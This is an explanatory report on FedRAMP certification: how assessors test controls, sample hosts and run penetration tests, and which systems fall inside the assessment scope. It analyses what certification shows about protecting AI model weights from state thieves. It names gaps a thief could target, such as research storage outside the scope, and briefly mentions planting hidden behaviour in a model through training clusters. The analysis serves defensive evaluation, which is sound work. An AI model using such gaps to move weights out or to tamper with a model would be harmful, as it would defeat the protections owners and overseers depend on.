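# What a FedRAMP authorization shows about a provider's ability to protect model weights

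## What is a FedRAMP authorization, and what does it assert?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. An independent firm examines a service once, FedRAMP reviews the result, and any federal agency can then build on that work instead of starting its own examination. The programme dates from 2011. Its July 2026 test of providers' contact addresses covered 662 services (FedRAMP, 2026). AI companies are also seeking authorization, and FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of prioritized AI services in September 2025, according to its 2026 changelog.

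A FedRAMP authorization asserts less than its name suggests, although ProPublica reported in 2026 that many buyers treat it as a government seal of good cybersecurity. Someone deciding whether to trust a provider with the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, needs to know what the authorization asserts before judging how much reassurance it gives. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. The hardest thief to stop is a state attacker, a hacking operation that a government runs or backs, with staff, money and time that criminals rarely have.

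### Levels of harm and lists of controls

FedRAMP builds on an older law, the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which Congress revised in 2014 under a slightly different name. FISMA makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information, including information on someone else's computers. It also assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards, according to the introduction to one of them, FIPS 199.

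The Low, Moderate and High levels come from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199). Officials assess the harm that would result if information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. They rate a limited adverse effect Low, a serious one Moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one High. The highest of the three ratings normally sets the level for the whole system.

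The level determines which safeguards apply. They come from another NIST publication, SP 800-53, a catalogue in which each safeguard is called a "control". Controls vary widely and include requiring a second proof of identity from administrators, screening staff, keeping visitor records and fitting emergency lighting.

FedRAMP has chosen a baseline, or minimum list of controls, for each level. The current baselines are called Rev5 because they follow the fifth revision of the catalogue. They date from May 2023, when FedRAMP published *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023). They omit the programme management family of controls, which remains the agencies' job. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. In a lighter version of Low, the assessor tests only 66 controls and the provider merely attests to the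 other 90.

FedRAMP's 2026 certification rules drop one control, the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), from each list. In a POA&M, a provider lists its known weaknesses, with an owner and a date for fixing each. The rules also rename the levels.

| Old name | Name since May 2026 | Harm if protection fails | Controls in 2023 | Controls in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Class B | Limited | 156 | 155 |
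| Moderate | Class C | Serious | 323 | 322 |
| High | Class D | Severe or catastrophic | 410 | 409 |

This scale measures potential damage, not the strength of the attacker, so a "High" rating doesn't mean that a system was built to withstand the strongest attackers. NIST treats threat information separately, and an agency combines it with the category when it assesses risk. For example, a set of tax records gets its level from the harm that exposure would do to the agency and the taxpayers, whether the most likely thief is a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service.

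The damage being rated is also damage to the government and the people it serves. FedRAMP's 2026 definitions limit "federal customer data" to data that agency customers own, and the weights of a commercial model normally belong to the company that trained it. If an agency gave a chatbot only published regulations, that use would rate Low, even though a rival government might pay a great deal for the underlying model. The assessment's scope determines whether it covers the machines holding the weights.

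The White House also tried to make FedRAMP take attackers into account. In July 2024 Shalanda Young, then director of its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directed FedRAMP to tailor its control lists using an analysis of the most serious threats, in collaboration with the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The directive is in memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), which sets policy for the programme. Such an analysis could change which controls a level contains, but not how a system gets its level. The 2026 control totals are within one control of those from 2023.

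### Who does what

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP introduced a "do once, use many times" approach to these assessments. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 and placed it within the General Services Administration (GSA). The U.S. Code requires GSA to keep a secure store of the assessment packages so that agencies can share them. By the time of Young's later memorandum, agencies had reused existing authorizations hundreds of times, across more than 300 services.

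The provider does most of the work. It chooses the class it wants, puts the controls in place and assembles a package of documents and evidence. It is responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including any part a consultant wrote. It also hires and pays the assessor, the independent firm that examines the service. FedRAMP must recognize these firms, which it called third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs) until 2026. For Class B and above, the assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies. If it is between three and nine months old, the assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed.

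The FedRAMP office, inside GSA, then reviews the package and decides whether to approve the service. Its 2026 definitions call FedRAMP "the final assessor". A separate FedRAMP Board of federal technology leaders, appointed by OMB, sets the requirements but does not take part in decisions on individual services. The agency's authorizing official makes the last decision, weighing the risk for the agency's intended use.

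A service can reach approval by two paths. On the agency path, a sponsoring agency reviews the service and signs its own approval, and FedRAMP then checks the package. On the programme path, the provider applies directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor.

### Certification is not permission to operate

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a federal agency's formal decision to accept the risk of using a particular system. FedRAMP certification, called FedRAMP authorization until 2026, is the programme's decision about a cloud service and does not give any agency permission to use that service. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules for agencies, an agency must still complete the ATO process for any system that uses a certified service, and must send FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter.

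The shared word "authorization" caused confusion. In a January 2026 proposal for new names, FedRAMP reported that providers frequently mistook its approval for a government-wide ATO, and that federal employees often believed they could use any authorized service without their agency's oversight. Some agency security officials took inappropriate risks because they thought FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing the service, sometimes without reviewing the package. If officials with access to the package make this mistake, a private customer who sees only the word on a provider's website can easily make it too.

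An agency may treat a FedRAMP assessment as a sufficient basis for its own authorization decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment and materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". The statute's presumption applies to the assessment, but Young's memorandum in one place extends it to the service's security posture itself, which it calls "presumptively adequate for use by Federal agencies". The memorandum limits the presumption to uses at or below the approved level, and the presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring, meaning the scans, reports and reassessments that follow the first approval.

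An agency can set the presumption aside if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package provides, or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient" and records the reasons. Without a demonstrable need, the 2026 rules bar agencies from requiring extra information or materials from a certified provider, although they may ask for clarification.

No one outside the federal government has to apply the presumption, so an AI developer choosing where to keep its weights can demand any evidence the provider is willing to share. Because the presumption is meant to spare agencies from repeating one another's work, it adds nothing to the assessor's findings. The section of the law containing it expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

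### The rules of June 2026

In January 2026 FedRAMP (2026) released six proposals to complete its modernization under the 2022 law and Young's memorandum. On 4 May it replaced "authorization" with "certification" and levels with classes in the Marketplace, its public list of services. It published the full Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June.

Classes B, C and D replaced Low, Moderate and High, while Class A is new. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Class A as transitional, for providers that plan to seek a higher class. A provider can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, which is a commercial audit report, from the past 12 months. Examination by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor before entry is optional. Agencies should not authorize a Class A service for longer than 12 months unless its provider is seeking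 a higher class. A service described only as "FedRAMP certified" may therefore not yet have been examined by any FedRAMP-recognized assessor, so anyone relying on that description needs to ask which class the service holds.

FedRAMP officially defines a class as a category of assurance, from minimal at A to significant at D, while the law firm also describes the classes as levels of security. In its January proposal, FedRAMP said that its levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall", only the coverage and depth of the assessment materials. It wrote that about numbered levels, which it later replaced with letters, but it also explains the class as "the depth of assessment coverage and requirements". The disclaimer slightly understates the difference between classes. A Class D provider on the Rev5 route has to account for 409 controls and a Class B provider for 155, and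 some of the additional controls, such as separate test environments, are real protections. Still, a class records what the provider had to address and document, and doesn't measure how well the service would withstand an attack.

A certification has a type as well as a class. The type is the route the provider took. On the Rev5 route, the assessment covers the controls one by one and relies mainly on documented plans. FedRAMP described a Rev5 approval in January as "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The newer route, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and relies mainly on measured outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP did not grant the first full 20x certification at Class C until November 2026.

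Class D is not yet open on the 20x route. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* outlines a planned pilot for at most ten services, with final packages due in March 2027. FedRAMP reserves Class D for work where a failure "may lead to catastrophic harm, including loss of life", so the new route still classifies services by potential harm. So far, 20x has accepted only services that run on infrastructure FedRAMP had already certified, so a company that operates its own data centres still needs Rev5.

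The new rules take effect for existing services in steps. The rules on finding, fixing and reporting vulnerabilities apply to every certified service from 7 December 2026. A provider that is not ready may continue under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke its certification. The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), but an existing service has a grace period until its first independent assessment begun after that date. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. The new rules run until the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), about a year after the legal presumption is currently due to expire. In most cases, an authorization cited in December 2026 therefore rests on an assessment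 under the older rules.

### Expert judge or supplier of information

According to Young's memorandum, FedRAMP "must be an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. Its staff should be able to examine complex architectures and encryption, and to make providers fix weaknesses quickly. They might also use a "red team" of experts who attack a system as an enemy would. But Young added that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service".

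GSA described the programme's role more narrowly in 2026, telling ProPublica that it is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. GSA was responding to ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP approved in December 2024 despite its own reviewers' lack of confidence. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 memorandum, objected that the public does not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

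The law partly supports GSA's narrow account. Congress defined the package as the essential information an agency can use to decide whether to authorize a system, and it left the FISMA duties with the agencies. But FedRAMP's rules site still publishes OMB's 2024 memorandum, with a note that it replaced the old programme "in its entirety". The narrow account also fits the programme path poorly, because no sponsoring agency has made a judgement for FedRAMP to pass along. In Young's scheme, the FedRAMP director signs these approvals, and the signature means that FedRAMP assessed the service's security posture and found it acceptable for reuse. The agency path exists only for Rev5, so once Rev5 applications close in June 2027, newly certified commercial services will come through FedRAMP alone.

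FedRAMP's office is too small to study hundreds of architectures in depth. ProPublica counted roughly two dozen remaining employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Spread over 662 services, that is about 28 services per employee and $15,000 per service a year, before counting the work on new applications. The office can check whether a package is complete and query what looks wrong in it. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews too. Someone deciding where to put model weights is better off reading the certificate as GSA does. For Class B and above, it means that an assessor paid by the provider examined the service against the requirements for its class, and that FedRAMP found the record sufficient for an agency to make its own decision.

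## What does an assessor test, and how?

An assessor tests whether a provider has the safeguards it describes and whether they work. Most of the work is checking documents, settings and procedures against the list of controls for the provider's class, and a smaller part is attacking the service to find weaknesses. Under the older Rev5 procedure, which most certificates are still based on, the assessor writes a plan, carries it out and delivers a report.

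### A Rev5 assessment from plan to report

The provider first writes a system security plan, which describes the service and explains how it meets each control. FedRAMP advises providers to draw these explanations from real engineering work, such as configurations, tickets and incident records. The assessor then checks the plan's many claims.

The assessor then writes a security assessment plan. Control CA-02 in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires the plan to describe the controls under assessment, the procedure for each, the assessment environment and the assessment team. The authorizing official or a representative has to approve the plan before testing starts.

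NIST's SP 800-53A, a companion to the control catalogue, sets out the procedures and defines three methods. Assessors examine material such as written policies and firewall settings, interview the people who run the system, and test safeguards by making them operate and comparing the result with what should happen. Rev5 ties each control to particular methods, as the assessment firm Schellman notes in *FedRAMP 20x Updates* (2026). The choice of method matters because a policy can pass examination even if nobody follows it.

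The assessor also runs vulnerability scans, in which software compares machines with lists of known flaws and insecure settings. Under the older rules, the provider scanned every month and the assessor had to run all the scans itself at least once a year, according to FedRAMP. The scans covered operating systems, databases, web applications, containers (packaged pieces of software) and service configurations. A scan can cover thousands of machines in a night, but it finds only what is on its lists. The penetration test, in which people try to break in, is meant to find flaws that scans miss.

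The results go into a security assessment report, which includes a table of risks. For each problem found in a penetration test, FedRAMP (2022) asked for a description, the impact on the system, a recommended fix, a risk rating and the evidence. On the agency path, the assessor usually also recommends whether the official should authorize the service.

Many controls leave values blank. For example, AC-07 requires a limit on failed login attempts but doesn't set the number. FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks. In June 2026, *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP was removing the vast majority of its values. FedRAMP had found that almost no provider tried to exceed them, so a minimum of one check every 30 days became everyone's target, even for companies whose commercial service might do the check daily. Providers now enter the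 values they use, and FedRAMP and the agencies can review them.

FedRAMP expects this to produce better security and more accurate documents. It may well do so at companies that already exceeded the minimum. But two services in the same class can then pass the same control with different numbers, so a customer has to read the entries to find out what the assessor tested against.

### One control from text to finding

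The full text of control IA-02(01) is "Implement multi-factor authentication for access to privileged accounts." Privileged accounts belong to administrators, who can change the system or read what it stores. Multi-factor authentication means a password alone isn't enough to log in. The control applies at Classes B, C and D. FedRAMP adds that the method must resist phishing, which means using fake messages or websites to trick people into giving up their credentials. A hardware security key meets this requirement because it responds only to the real site. A code from a text message doesn't, because a victim can type it into a fake login page and the attacker can use it at once.

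Suppose a provider writes that all 40 of its administrators sign in through one central login service, which demands a hardware key. An assessor might check the claim as follows:

1. Examine the login service's policy, and compare the provider's list of administrators with the accounts that exist on the servers.
2. Interview several administrators about how they sign in, and what they do if they lose a key or the login service goes down.
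3. Test the login by having an administrator try to enter with only a password, then try the other ways in, such as remote consoles and programming interfaces.

In this invented case, the policy is correct and the central login doesn't accept a password alone. But an administrator mentions in the interview that the team keeps an emergency account for outages, and the assessor logs in to it with only a password.

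The finding would record the account, the successful login as evidence, and the impact, which is that anyone with one password could control the whole service. The recommended fix might be a hardware key kept in a safe. A High rating would be reasonable, but a finding doesn't automatically block approval. The provider can fix the problem before the report is final or carry it forward as a known weakness.

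An assessor who read only the policy would have passed this control, so anyone using a report as evidence should look at how the assessor tested each control as well as at the result.

The assessor must check IA-02(01) every year, but this isn't required for every control. For example, FedRAMP includes AC-04 at Classes C and D but does not mark it for annual assessment. AC-04 governs where information may travel within a service and between connected systems, so it bears directly on whether a thief could move a copy of a model out.

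### Verification and validation

In 2026 FedRAMP divided the assessor's task, for both Rev5 and 20x, into verification (checking that the provider built what it documented) and validation (checking that the safeguard has the intended effect). FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to do both for every service at Class B or above. They must examine the safeguards at a technical level, reading the underlying code where appropriate, rather than only reviewing documents or screenshots.

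In FedRAMP's firewall example, a provider verifies that the blocking rules are in place, preferably by showing the assessor how it deploys them from a central source. It then validates the rules by showing that the firewall blocks traffic, for instance with counts of allowed and blocked traffic. For the administrators' login, verification would confirm that the policy requires a key, and validation would confirm that a login without one fails.

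A screenshot is weak evidence for either purpose because it shows one screen at one moment, and the provider usually chooses which screen. In the invented case above, a genuine screenshot of the login policy would not have shown the emergency account.

CA-02, which predates these rules, calls for an assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". But FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes the traditional approach as "just determining if they meet the control", so the new rules should at least make shallow assessments harder to defend. They also require the assessor to check every applicable FedRAMP rule as well as the controls. This adds hundreds of items, though FedRAMP expects most of them to be quick to check.

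On the programme path, FedRAMP also no longer requires a separate assessment plan or report, and the assessor no longer makes an overall recommendation. Instead, the assessor writes a short summary of its process and findings for each requirement. The provider puts each summary in a Security Decision Record, beside its own account of how it meets the requirement. An overall summary, including failures and disputes, goes into another document that the provider maintains. The assessor must then confirm that the provider hasn't altered the meaning.

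This arrangement puts each claim next to its evidence, which should help readers. It also removes a document that the assessor wrote and controlled, along with the plan that fixed the tests in advance. Without that plan, readers will find it harder to notice a test that was never run, unless the summaries are specific about what the assessor examined and how.

In an agency-sponsored Rev5 assessment, the agency may still demand the old plan, report and recommendation, and even screenshots, in addition to the modern materials that FedRAMP requires. The verification and validation rules have applied to new 20x applications since 4 July 2026 and will apply to new Rev5 applications from 1 January 2027, so the assessor for an older Rev5 certificate may not have followed them.

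### The same login under 20x

On the 20x route, an assessor would not test IA-02(01) by itself. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators. The relevant one, in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), calls for passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor login. FedRAMP relates it to 17 controls, including IA-02(01). The first set of indicators, published for the pilot (FedRAMP, 2025), had a separate one for multi-factor login, but the current set does not.

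The provider decides how to measure the outcome. The pilot's version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required it to record its goals with clear pass and fail criteria, the accounts or machines it would check, and the automated checks it would run and how often. For the 40 administrators, it might write a program that lists every privileged account each hour and reports a failure if any lacks a hardware key.

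The assessor then has to examine the program as well as the login. For each important check, FedRAMP tells assessors to trace where the data comes from, what code processes it, what counts as failure, and what the provider does when the check fails. It warns them not to rely on the dashboard alone, because a green status can hide missing accounts or an incomplete inventory.

For example, if the emergency account exists only on the servers, and the program takes its list of accounts from the central login service, the check will miss the account and pass every hour. An assessor could catch this by independently listing the accounts on the servers. The assessor could also create a harmless administrator account without a key and see whether the check fails.

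A sound check of this kind is better evidence than an annual login test, because it would catch an account added a week after that test. But an unsound check can produce a long record that is falsely reassuring. The provider also has some room to decide what is "feasible", so the assessor has to judge the reasons for any exception.

Assessors are still learning how to do 20x assessments. FedRAMP's second 20x pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors were unsure how deep their tests should go and how much they should cover. Early 20x certificates may therefore rest on different amounts of testing.

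### What a sample can miss

Assessors can't always check every machine by hand, so they often check a sample. A sample usually includes common faults but often misses rare ones.

Suppose a provider runs thousands of servers, or hosts, and one in a hundred has a dangerous setting. If an assessor checks 25 hosts at random, each has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance of missing every faulty host is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. More generally, if a share *p* of hosts is faulty and the assessor checks *n*, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

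| Faulty hosts | Chance that 25 checks miss them all | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If one host in a hundred is bad, the assessor would have to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a sample of 25 hosts turns up no faults, the assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 11%.

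The calculation assumes a random sample and scattered faults, but real fleets often depart from both assumptions. If a provider builds all its web servers from one template, a fault in the template appears on all of them, so checking one server will find it. Assessors may also choose a "representative" sample, with one host of each type. This works well for template faults, but an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine, and the sample is likely to miss one that an engineer changed by hand.

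Automated checks can remove the problem by covering every host. FedRAMP says assessors' evidence should include complete sets of automated checks, but it allows sampling where a full review would add little or isn't possible. If the provider has a complete inventory, reads the actual setting on each host and counts a missing result as a failure, the 78% figure falls to zero for that setting at that moment.

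The usual weak point of an automated check is its inventory of hosts. If the inventory lists 9,900 of 10,000 hosts, the dashboard will show 100% coverage, and running the check more often will never reach the other 100. Forgotten machines also tend to miss updates, so their fault rate is probably higher than average. A mistake in the check's code is worse, since it gives the same wrong answer for every host. Even a perfect check of a setting can't find an undiscovered software flaw or an administrator who takes a bribe.

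### The penetration test

A penetration test is the part of the assessment that most resembles an attack. Testers try to exploit weaknesses and to combine several small ones into a route through the system. Under its 2022 guidance, FedRAMP requires six lines of attack:

- Testers send phishing emails to the provider's administrators and to managers who may influence them.
- They attack the service from the public internet.
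- They take a customer account with the highest available permissions and try to reach the provider's own management systems.
- They use one customer's account to try to get into another customer's.
- They attack through the service's mobile app, if it has one.
- They attack through any software that customers must install to use the service.

The attempt to reach the management systems is especially relevant to model weights, because an intruder who gains control of those systems may be able to read whatever the provider stores, including files that no customer can see.

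The assessment firm must do the testing, although it can use the provider's existing phishing programme if it evaluates the results independently. The team leader needs a recognized industry credential. The first test must take place no more than six months before the assessor submits its report, and later tests must take place at least every 12 months unless the authorizing body agrees otherwise. The plan must give start and end dates, but the guidance sets no minimum duration for the testing.

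The rules favour the testers in several ways. They work on the live service, since test copies are rarely identical to it, and they know all its public addresses. The provider lets their phishing emails through its filters and bypasses web firewalls and other blocking devices. This is sensible when time is short, because the testers can look for flaws behind the outer defences instead of spending the week getting past them.

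The same arrangement makes the test a poor measure of whether the provider would notice a real intruder. In the phishing exercise, for example, the assessor counts how many people click and how many enter a password. But these people immediately learn from the fake page that it was a test, and the assessor must destroy any credentials it collects, whereas a real attacker would use them to get further into the provider's systems.

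The test also leaves some things out. If a service runs on another authorized cloud, the assessor doesn't have to retest that cloud. Testers may not test third-party systems without documented permission. The guidance excludes attacks that exploit the provider's relationships with suppliers, customers and partners, and relies on the written controls for those. It urges assessors to consider malicious employees, but none of the six lines of attack starts from a provider administrator's account.

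Providers also have some influence over how severe the test is. They agree on the lines of attack with the assessor, and FedRAMP encourages them to report proposed exercises that "seem too severe". However, an authorizing official must approve any departure from the required lines of attack, and the assessor may record a refusal as a High-risk finding.

The new rules are looser. The 2026 text of the penetration-testing control, CA-08, doesn't mention the six lines of attack and lets the provider set the frequency and the target systems. A separate control requiring an independent tester applies only at Classes C and D. FedRAMP now treats penetration testing as part of finding vulnerabilities, and its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lists it as one of nine appropriate techniques, alongside scanning and bug bounties. For 20x, FedRAMP maps CA-08 to the vulnerability rule rather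 than to any of the 46 Key Security Indicators.

FedRAMP has also told assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that they can't find in writing on its website. Agency-sponsored Rev5 assessments may still follow the older documents. For other assessments, a customer who cares about the six lines of attack should ask to see the scope, dates and results of the latest test rather than infer them from the certificate.

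### Red teams and real intruders

FedRAMP Rev5 added a requirement for red-team exercises, separate from the standard penetration test, as Schellman explains. The control, CA-08(02), applies at Moderate (Class C) and High (Class D) but not at Low (Class B), and the assessor must check it every year.

A penetration test is mainly a search for weaknesses. A red-team exercise can also show whether the security staff detect and remove an intruder, provided that most of the staff don't know the exercise is happening. But the control only requires exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries" and lets the provider specify which ones. It doesn't specify whether the staff know about the exercise or how long it lasts.

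Class D also requires the provider to choose one or more specialized assessments from a list. The list includes insider-threat assessment and tests for data leakage, both of which would be very useful to someone guarding weights, but it also includes ordinary vulnerability scanning. A Class D service may therefore have had a thorough test for data theft or no such test.

Even a thorough exercise is much smaller than a long covert operation by a state. Testers work to agreed dates and a fixed scope, must report what they find, and try to find as many weaknesses as they can in the time. A state attacker after model weights needs only one route to one set of files and a way to copy them out unnoticed. It can wait months for an administrator to make a mistake, break into a supplier first, recruit an employee, or save a secret software flaw for the right moment. The penetration-test rules exclude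 some of these methods.

FedRAMP's 2022 guidance includes foreign adversaries among the threats to consider, specifically those who move from a provider's international networks into its US government service. It also lists the removal of stolen data as one of the goals of testing, though FedRAMP accepts that no test can pursue every goal on every service. FedRAMP later proposed a modest standard for individual testers: two years of experience and an exam in "basic penetration knowledge", with a practical exercise using standard tools. Many testers are far better than that, but a customer can't tell from the certificate whether such testers did the work.

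The provider lowers some defences for the test, which gives the tester one advantage over a state attacker, who would have to get past them. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that the service has no easy flaws of the kinds the testers looked for, but weak evidence that the provider could stop, or even detect, a patient theft. To imitate such a theft more closely, a developer can give a red team one administrator's account, tell only a few executives, and see whether the team can copy out a dummy file as large as the model before anyone stops it.

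## Which systems are covered, and which safeguards are inherited?

An assessor tests only the systems inside the assessment scope, known until recently as the authorization boundary. A developer could honestly pass every test while storing model weights on machines the assessor never saw. This matters more for weights than for most assets because a developer usually keeps copies in several places, and a thief needs only one copy.

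Most services run on a larger company's cloud and rely on many of its safeguards. Even for systems within the authorization's scope, part of the evidence therefore comes from a different assessor's examination of that larger company.

### The scope rule

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The certified service consists of only these resources.

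FedRAMP defines the terms broadly. Federal customer data is anything an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, such as prompts and attached files. Handling includes any action, from reading to deleting. A resource can be a server, code, a written procedure or an employee. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", so borderline cases require judgement.

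The provider determines the scope, documents it in the package, and maps how information moves through the service. The assessor has to check the scope along with the other FedRAMP rules, and FedRAMP can question the result. But an assessor can object to the omission of a system only if they know it exists.

FedRAMP wants scopes to be narrow. In the first version of the standard, FedRAMP (2025) expected providers to include "the minimum number of components". FedRAMP's *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, a draft from January 2025, had explained that if providers and assessors spread their effort over systems that pose negligible risk, they have less left for the ones that matter. This is a good argument for agency data, since auditing a provider's marketing website does not protect tax records. It works less well for weights, because a system with no connection to agency data may still hold a complete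 copy of the model.

A provider can describe additional systems in a supplement to its package. It must clearly mark these systems as separate, and including them doesn't make them certified. A developer could still use the supplement to give customers evidence of how it guards its research storage.

### The older boundary diagram

Many Rev5 certificates still rest on an older approach. FedRAMP (2021), in its guidance on authorization boundaries, told providers to draw a diagram with a prominent red border around everything in the assessment. The diagram had to show every tool and service mentioned in the security plan, whether inside or outside the border, how they connected, and how administrators gained access. The assessor then compared the diagram with the inventory.

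Before the 2026 rule, the agency's authorizing official decided what to include in the authorization boundary, in consultation with the provider. Because that official would be accepting the risk on the agency's behalf, they had a reason to ask about anything left out. Under the 2026 rule, the provider decides, and on the programme path there is no sponsoring agency to challenge that decision before certification.

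The 2021 guidance also placed a test environment inside the authorization boundary if it contained federal data or if federal staff had access to it, even just for training. An engineer's laptop was inside if it processed or stored federal data or metadata without going through a jump host, a secured machine that administrators must connect through to reach the others. Corporate services, which the provider ran for its own daily business, were outside if they held no federal data or sensitive metadata.

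In April 2025 FedRAMP proposed replacing the boundary with the current test. It argued in *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) that the word "boundary" caused confusion, because an agency's own authorization always includes extra resources from the agency's side.

The 2026 rule loosened some requirements. In 2021, an outside service that handled federal data had to fall within the authorization boundary or hold its own authorization at the same level or higher, unless an agency accepted an exception. Under the 2026 rule, the provider must document how and why it uses each relevant outside service and what it does to limit the impact. Software that a provider supplies for agencies to install on their own computers used to be within the boundary but is now generally outside it.

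The 2026 rule follows the same timetable as the verification and validation rules, so an existing Rev5 service can keep its old boundary until the first independent assessment that begins after 1 January 2027. Rev5 providers could switch earlier, but FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) required them to notify FedRAMP. Someone reading a Rev5 package in December 2026 would therefore need to check which approach the provider used.

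### An AI developer's systems, one by one

A commercial model's weights belong to the provider, so they are not federal customer data. FedRAMP noted in 2025 that federal information typically does not include what a provider produces outside a government contract. If an agency uploads a model itself, however, the weights are agency content like any other file. A commercial model further trained on agency data is harder to classify, because the provider owns the original model and the agency supplied the data used to change it.

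A commercial model's weights can still come into scope if they are likely to affect agency data. Someone who altered the weights could make the model give an agency false answers, and someone who deleted them could stop the service. A provider may have good reason to put the weights in scope because of these risks, but not because of theft, since a foreign government could run a stolen copy while every agency prompt remained secret, accurate and available. Once the weights are in scope, the access controls on the systems that store them should also hinder a thief.

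The table applies the 2026 rule to a typical developer that trains its own models and sells a chat service to agencies.

| System | In scope? | Main reason | Holds weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chat service | Yes | Stores and processes what agency users type | Not usually |
| Servers that answer agency queries | Yes | Process the prompts | Yes |
| Storage from which those servers load the model | Probably | Tampering there would change the service | Yes |
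| Training clusters | Usually not | Have no agency data | Yes |
| Research storage | Usually not | Has no agency data | Yes, often in many versions |
| Administrators' laptops | Arguable | May be able to reach agency data | Rarely |
| Researchers' laptops | Usually not | Cannot reach agency data | Rarely, but may give access to them |
| Code repositories | Arguable | Code kept there becomes part of the service | Rarely |

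A FedRAMP authorization is the strongest evidence of weight protection on the servers that answer queries. The prompt and the weights must be on the same machines while the model is running, so safeguards for one also protect the other to some extent. But this applies only to the servers that answer agencies' queries. If other customers' queries go to separate servers, those may hold the same weights and be outside the authorization's scope.

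There is a reasonable argument for including training clusters too, because an attacker who controlled one could plant hidden behaviour in a model that later reached the government service. A provider might reply that it tests every model before release, so tampering is unlikely to affect agency data, but the strength of that reply depends on the tests. If the cluster can send a new model to the government service with no independent check, the provider has a weak case for excluding the cluster.

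Code repositories raise a similar problem. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reads the 2021 guidance as leaving source-code management systems outside the boundary if they contain no federal data. However, the 2026 definition of a resource explicitly includes code, and someone who can change code that deploys automatically can change how the service treats agency data. The system that deploys the code therefore belongs in scope, even if the repository where engineers write early drafts does not.

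The January 2025 draft, which FedRAMP never adopted in that form, set much the same boundary. It included login systems, management tools, encryption keys and privileged security tools, and let providers exclude corporate email and development environments whose failure was unlikely to affect federal information directly. Assessors would have reviewed the connections to these excluded systems but not tested the systems themselves. The draft also suggested that engineers who run a service might need to show how they wipe their laptops before disposal, even if the underlying cloud provider wipes its own disks.

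Some evidence carries over to systems outside the scope. If a company uses one login service for everything, an assessor's finding that the service requires hardware keys is also evidence about access to research storage. It doesn't show how many researchers can open that storage, or whether anyone would notice if one of them copied a model out of it.

FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf, so leaving out research storage is consistent with its purpose. But this leaves a large gap for anyone relying on the authorization as evidence that weights are protected, because a thief can target the unassessed copy in research storage.

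### What the AI companies' certificates cover

Several AI products now have a FedRAMP certification or are seeking one. The public record usually identifies the product, the route and the class, but gives much less information about which machines are in scope.

| Product | Route and class | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot, Moderate (Class C) | Certified |
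| Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform | 20x, Moderate (Class C) | Certified |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot, Low (Class B) | Certified |
| Anthropic's own 20x entry | 20x, class unknown | Not yet certified |
| Claude through Amazon's GovCloud | High (Class D) | Available through Amazon's authorized cloud |

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. FedRAMP lists the product as a Class C pilot on the programme path, with one agency authorization.

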